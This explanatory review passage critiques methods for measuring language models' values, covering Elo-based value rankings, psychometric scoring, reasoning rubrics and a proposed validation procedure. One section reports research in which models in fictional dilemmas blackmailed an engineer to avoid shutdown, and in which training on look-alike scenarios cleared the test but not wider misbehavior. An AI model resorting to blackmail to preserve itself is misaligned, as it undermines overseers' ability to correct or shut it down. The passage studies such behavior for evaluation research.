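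Small changes in the labeling question also affect the results. Claude found user values in 45% of conversations when the prompt asked only for those stated directly, and in 64% when it also counted strongly implied ones.

Human reviewers approved Claude's list of AI values in 79 of 80 conversations. But they were checking finished lists, which is easier than making their own and comparing, and the researchers did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another. The study also did not test whether the values predict anything. The counts depend on what users ask for, so a model that writes a lot of marketing copy will seem to have different values from one that gives family advice. To compare two models fairly, researchers would have to give both the same requests.

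### From choices to a ranking

Dilemmas give every model the same requests and force it to give something up. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of values behind each action. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which compares the values in models' short and long answers, describes one in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure is linked to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence to self, independence and privacy. A model that advises disclosure is therefore credited with six values at once.

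In Moral Foundations Theory's terms, the models favored care over loyalty, as they usually do on questionnaires. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) takes dilemmas that people have posted and uses a model to label each option with one core value. This avoids crediting six values for one choice, but it discards the other five.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, applied the same idea to AI safety. They drew up 16 classes of value from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,000 dilemmas for an imagined AI system and labeled the values behind each action. The researchers' method, LitmusValues, turns a model's choices into a ranking with Elo ratings, which chess federations use for players. The expected chance that value A beats value B is

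1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

Suppose that three values start at 1,000, and that the winner of each contest takes 32 points times the chance it had of losing. A model makes three choices:

| Choice | Truthfulness | Care | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ratings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truthfulness over care | 1,016 | 984 | 1,000 |
| Care over privacy | 1,016 | 1,001 | 983 |
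| Truthfulness over privacy | 1,030 | 1,001 | 969 |

Truthfulness ranks first, followed by care and then privacy. After many choices, a gap of 191 points means the higher-ranked value should win about 75% of the time.

Choices in real dilemmas are harder to interpret because each action has several labels. In one, an AI system has to report on another AI that may be dangerous but also provides healthcare to vulnerable people. Downplaying the risk is labelled as care and protection, while reporting accurately is labelled as protection, professionalism and truthfulness. If the model reports accurately, professionalism gets credit along with truthfulness, even if professionalism had no influence on the choice. A value will therefore rank high if it usually appears with one that the model favours.

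The leading models from every developer ranked privacy first or second, but their rankings of care varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 put care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put it tenth and eleventh. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between pairs of values, both put privacy fourteenth. Across all 16 values, the stated and inferred rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With so few values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the negative figures don't show that the two rankings are opposed.

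Chiu and colleagues argue that choices are also more consistent than stated preferences, but they tested the choices across five subject areas and the stated preferences across five wordings of the question. All the dilemmas used one prompt, in which "Action 1" always meant doing something and "Action 2" not doing it. A model that leans toward inaction, as models did in the study Dolan described, would appear to favor whichever values were assigned to inaction, and privacy could easily be one of them. Lin also cites a 2025 study in which renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to have.

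LitmusValues has at least been tested in a new setting, HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests. Among 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher did better on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher did worse (−0.48). Correlations for six of the 16 values were individually statistically significant, but they are not six separate findings, because one value's rating can rise only if others fall, and many of the models are related. The finding that truthfulness goes with 78% less power seeking within the dilemmas is weaker still. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both labels to the same actions, so the figure partly reflects how Claude uses the two words.

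### Scoring free text

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, score values from what a person or model writes, without ratings or forced choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo first breaks the text into short statements of opinion, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, which the researchers trained for the purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score for a relevant statement is

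score = probability of "supports" − probability of "opposes".

If the second model gives 0.90 to "supports" and 0.04 to "opposes", the statement scores 0.86. The average over all relevant statements is the writer's score for that value. The categories can come from any theory, and Ye and colleagues used four theories, including Schwartz's.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 791 blogs before turning to language models. Its scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an older word-counting method. They call these correlations "not strong" but count the fact that they are positive as support. The correlations are so close to zero that the two methods can hardly be measuring the same thing, though word counting may be the less accurate method.

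Across 17 language models, pairs of values from different theories that ought to go together correlated at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.21 for questionnaires. However, the scoring model had learned during training which values go together, and Ye and colleagues themselves suggest that this made the results more coherent. The pattern may therefore come from the scoring model rather than the 17 models it scored.

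They also report that 86.8% of the individual judgments agreed with a model's overall score, and call this stability. A model that supported nearly every value it was asked about would easily reach such a figure. The figure also does not measure how the judgments would change if someone reworded the questions.

In their most striking result, a simple classifier used the value scores to predict which models were safer and was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for questionnaire scores. But the safety ratings came from SALAD-Bench, and the researchers computed the value scores from replies to 100 prompts from the same benchmark's data. When a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, the refusal improves its safety rating and also counts as support for benign values. The classifier was therefore partly predicting a behavior from a sample of that behavior. A proper test would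 take the value scores from unrelated conversations.

### Grading the reasoning

A model can give acceptable advice for bad reasons, so *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning and accepts either conclusion. Its 1,000 scenarios come partly from DailyDilemmas and the LitmusValues dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for the scenarios, each weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. Suppose a scenario had only three criteria, with weights of +3, +2 and −3. A model that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (3 − 2 + 3)/8, or 0.50.

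Two groups of experts argued for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios, and their texts scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is good evidence that the criteria do not favor one verdict. There is more reason to doubt the grading. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b checks whether a response meets each criterion, and it scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, who did not fully agree with each other. It was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own reasoning.

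The score also favors longer reasoning, which meets more criteria, and the smallest model ranks first in three of the five model families. A second version of the score gives points per 1,000 characters, based on average length. A model that scores 60 with 4,000 characters then drops to 15, below one that scores 30 with 1,000. With this version, the largest model ranks first in four of the five families, so which model appears to reason best depends on an arbitrary decision about length.

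The main results also include scores for the models' thinking before they answer, or for a summary of it where the developer hides the original. Across models, these scores correlated with scores for the final answers at 0.47 after the adjustment for length and at 0.21 without it. With so few models, neither correlation is reliably above zero, so a good score for thinking is weak evidence about the advice a user will read.

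In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper proposes that such tests aim to measure moral competence, which means producing appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, and not just moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers for any reason. It recommends both confirmatory tests and adversarial ones, which try to make apparent competence break down.

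A model that ranks patients for an organ transplant should change its ranking if one patient becomes more urgently ill, but not if the patients swap names. A model could match doctors' rankings on ordinary cases and still fail either check. The roadmap is a way to design tests rather than a finished measure, so it has no scores to validate yet.

Researchers also have not settled what moral competence is. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which leaves out the reasons for acting. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks use different definitions and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

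### Turning questionnaire items into requests for advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, kept the content of psychological questionnaires but changed the model's task. They started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded the usable ones as advice, so that a statement about putting oneself in others' shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each of the 155 remaining statements. Each scenario offers one action that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it.

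Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept 2,262 that all three approved. Ten more people chose the better action in each. The abstract's figure of 23,000 scenarios seems to count these individual choices. The researchers then had 25 models give advice in their own words and used Gemini 3 Flash to label which action each reply recommended. Its labels matched the researchers' own in all 100 cases they checked. The labeling is more trustworthy than in the other measures because the labeling model only has to match each reply to one of two actions, not judge the reply's quality or name a value.

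Some of the best models recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of the scenarios where people largely agreed. When people were evenly divided, a model asked 20 times gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. One person asked 20 times would probably be consistent too, so it is better to compare ten people with ten models from different families. The models still agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. Ten people can split evenly by chance when the wider population leans one way, but this would explain only a small part of the gap between people and models.

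Models' descriptions of themselves predicted their advice poorly. The models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive choice. As in Jung and colleagues' study, though, the behavior consists of replies to written scenarios. The researchers also told the models to commit to one action, so the results may not hold for a chatbot that usually sets out both sides.

Nobody seems to have done this for the MFQ, but it would be easy to start. Researchers could rewrite the item about standing by family members who have done wrong as a recommendation that people should stand by them, and pair it with 16 scenarios about brothers, cousins and parents. People's choices in the same scenarios would supply the human baseline that existing studies of moral advice lack.

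### The four questions side by side

The table summarizes where each measure's categories come from, who does the labeling, how stable the results are and whether they predict anything new.

| Measure | Source of categories | Labels | Stability | Prediction in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: conversations | The conversations themselves | Claude, on Claude's replies | Rests on one labeling prompt | Not tested |
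| Chiu and colleagues: LitmusValues | Developers' published principles | Claude | Similar across subjects, with one prompt | Moderate correlations with HarmBench |
| Ye and colleagues: free text | Any theory of values | Two language models | Consistent across statements | Good, but on overlapping material |
| *MoReBench*: reasoning | Experts in moral philosophy | GPT-oss-120b | Ranking changes with the length rule | Unrelated to scores on other benchmarks |
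| Taubenfeld and colleagues: advice | Human questionnaires | Gemini, choosing between two actions | 16 scenarios per statement | Not tested beyond written scenarios |

Using several models to label text does not ensure that their labels match human judgment. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), 151 people and three language models rated 2,500 samples of model-written text. The language models could agree with one another and still differ from the people, so checking only whether the models agreed would not have revealed the difference.

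The same study built its questionnaire around five traits taken from the behavior of language models instead of human psychology. Models' descriptions of themselves matched their behavior on only one trait, how wordy they are. Better categories are therefore not enough to make self-description reliable.

### Why the test must differ from the training

A measure can also stop working once developers train on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. Anthropic had found that models in fictional dilemmas would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training to stop this in Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three such scenarios.

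| Additional training | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| About as many, with replies that discuss the ethics of the choice | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | About 1% |

The last two rows do equally well on this test. But in Anthropic's broader automated audit of how its models behave, the model trained on advice did best, and training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

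On the test alone, both methods would have appeared to fix the problem. The audit doesn't directly measure real-world behavior either. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes evaluations of this kind as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

Measures of values face the same risk. Many of the dilemmas they use are public, and the LitmusValues categories come from documents that developers already use to shape their models. A rising score for truthfulness could mean that a model has become more honest or that it has learned to recognize this kind of dilemma.

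### A procedure for validating a new measure

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, that studies which only administer a scale and report the scores have limited scientific value. Researchers who want to measure, for example, how much weight a model gives to loyalty when it advises people could follow the steps below, which start with the one that needs the fewest resources. The numerical limits are suggestions, and researchers should set their own before collecting data. On the published evidence, none of the measures above would pass every step.

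1. Define loyalty and write down what the score should predict. Then give people pairs of replies and ask which one gives more weight to loyalty. The measure fails if they cannot agree much better than chance, because no labeling model can then be right or wrong.

2. Have people and at least two labeling models from different developers label the same few hundred replies, without seeing one another's answers. The measure fails if the models agree with people clearly less than people agree among themselves, or if a labeling model favors replies from its own developer.

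3. Reword the requests, reverse the order of the options and change their names. Write half the scenarios so that the loyal choice is to act and half so that it is to hold back. The measure fails if these changes move a model's score by as much as the typical difference between two models.

4. Change one fact at a time. Advice about reporting a brother's crime may reasonably change if the crime was serious, but it should not change with the brother's name. A score that follows the name, or ignores the seriousness altogether, does not measure a considered view of loyalty.

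5. Check simpler explanations, such as the length of replies, general ability and a readiness to take sides. If the differences between models disappear after adjusting for these, the measure has failed as a measure of loyalty, though it may still describe something useful.

6. Predict behavior in a setting that shares no prompts, authors or labeling model with the original one. For example, scores from advice about families could predict how a model acting as an office assistant handles a request to cover for a colleague. The measure fails if it predicts no better than the name of the model's developer does.

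7. Repeat the test after further training, using new scenarios that the developer has never seen. If the score has risen on the old scenarios but not on the new ones, the model has learned the test.

The sixth step needs a realistic target. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that even in people, correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, researchers would need about 194 independent models. With 29 models, they would have that chance only if the correlation were about 0.5 or higher. It is more practical to average each model's behavior over many situations and use the correlation people show on the same tasks as the target.
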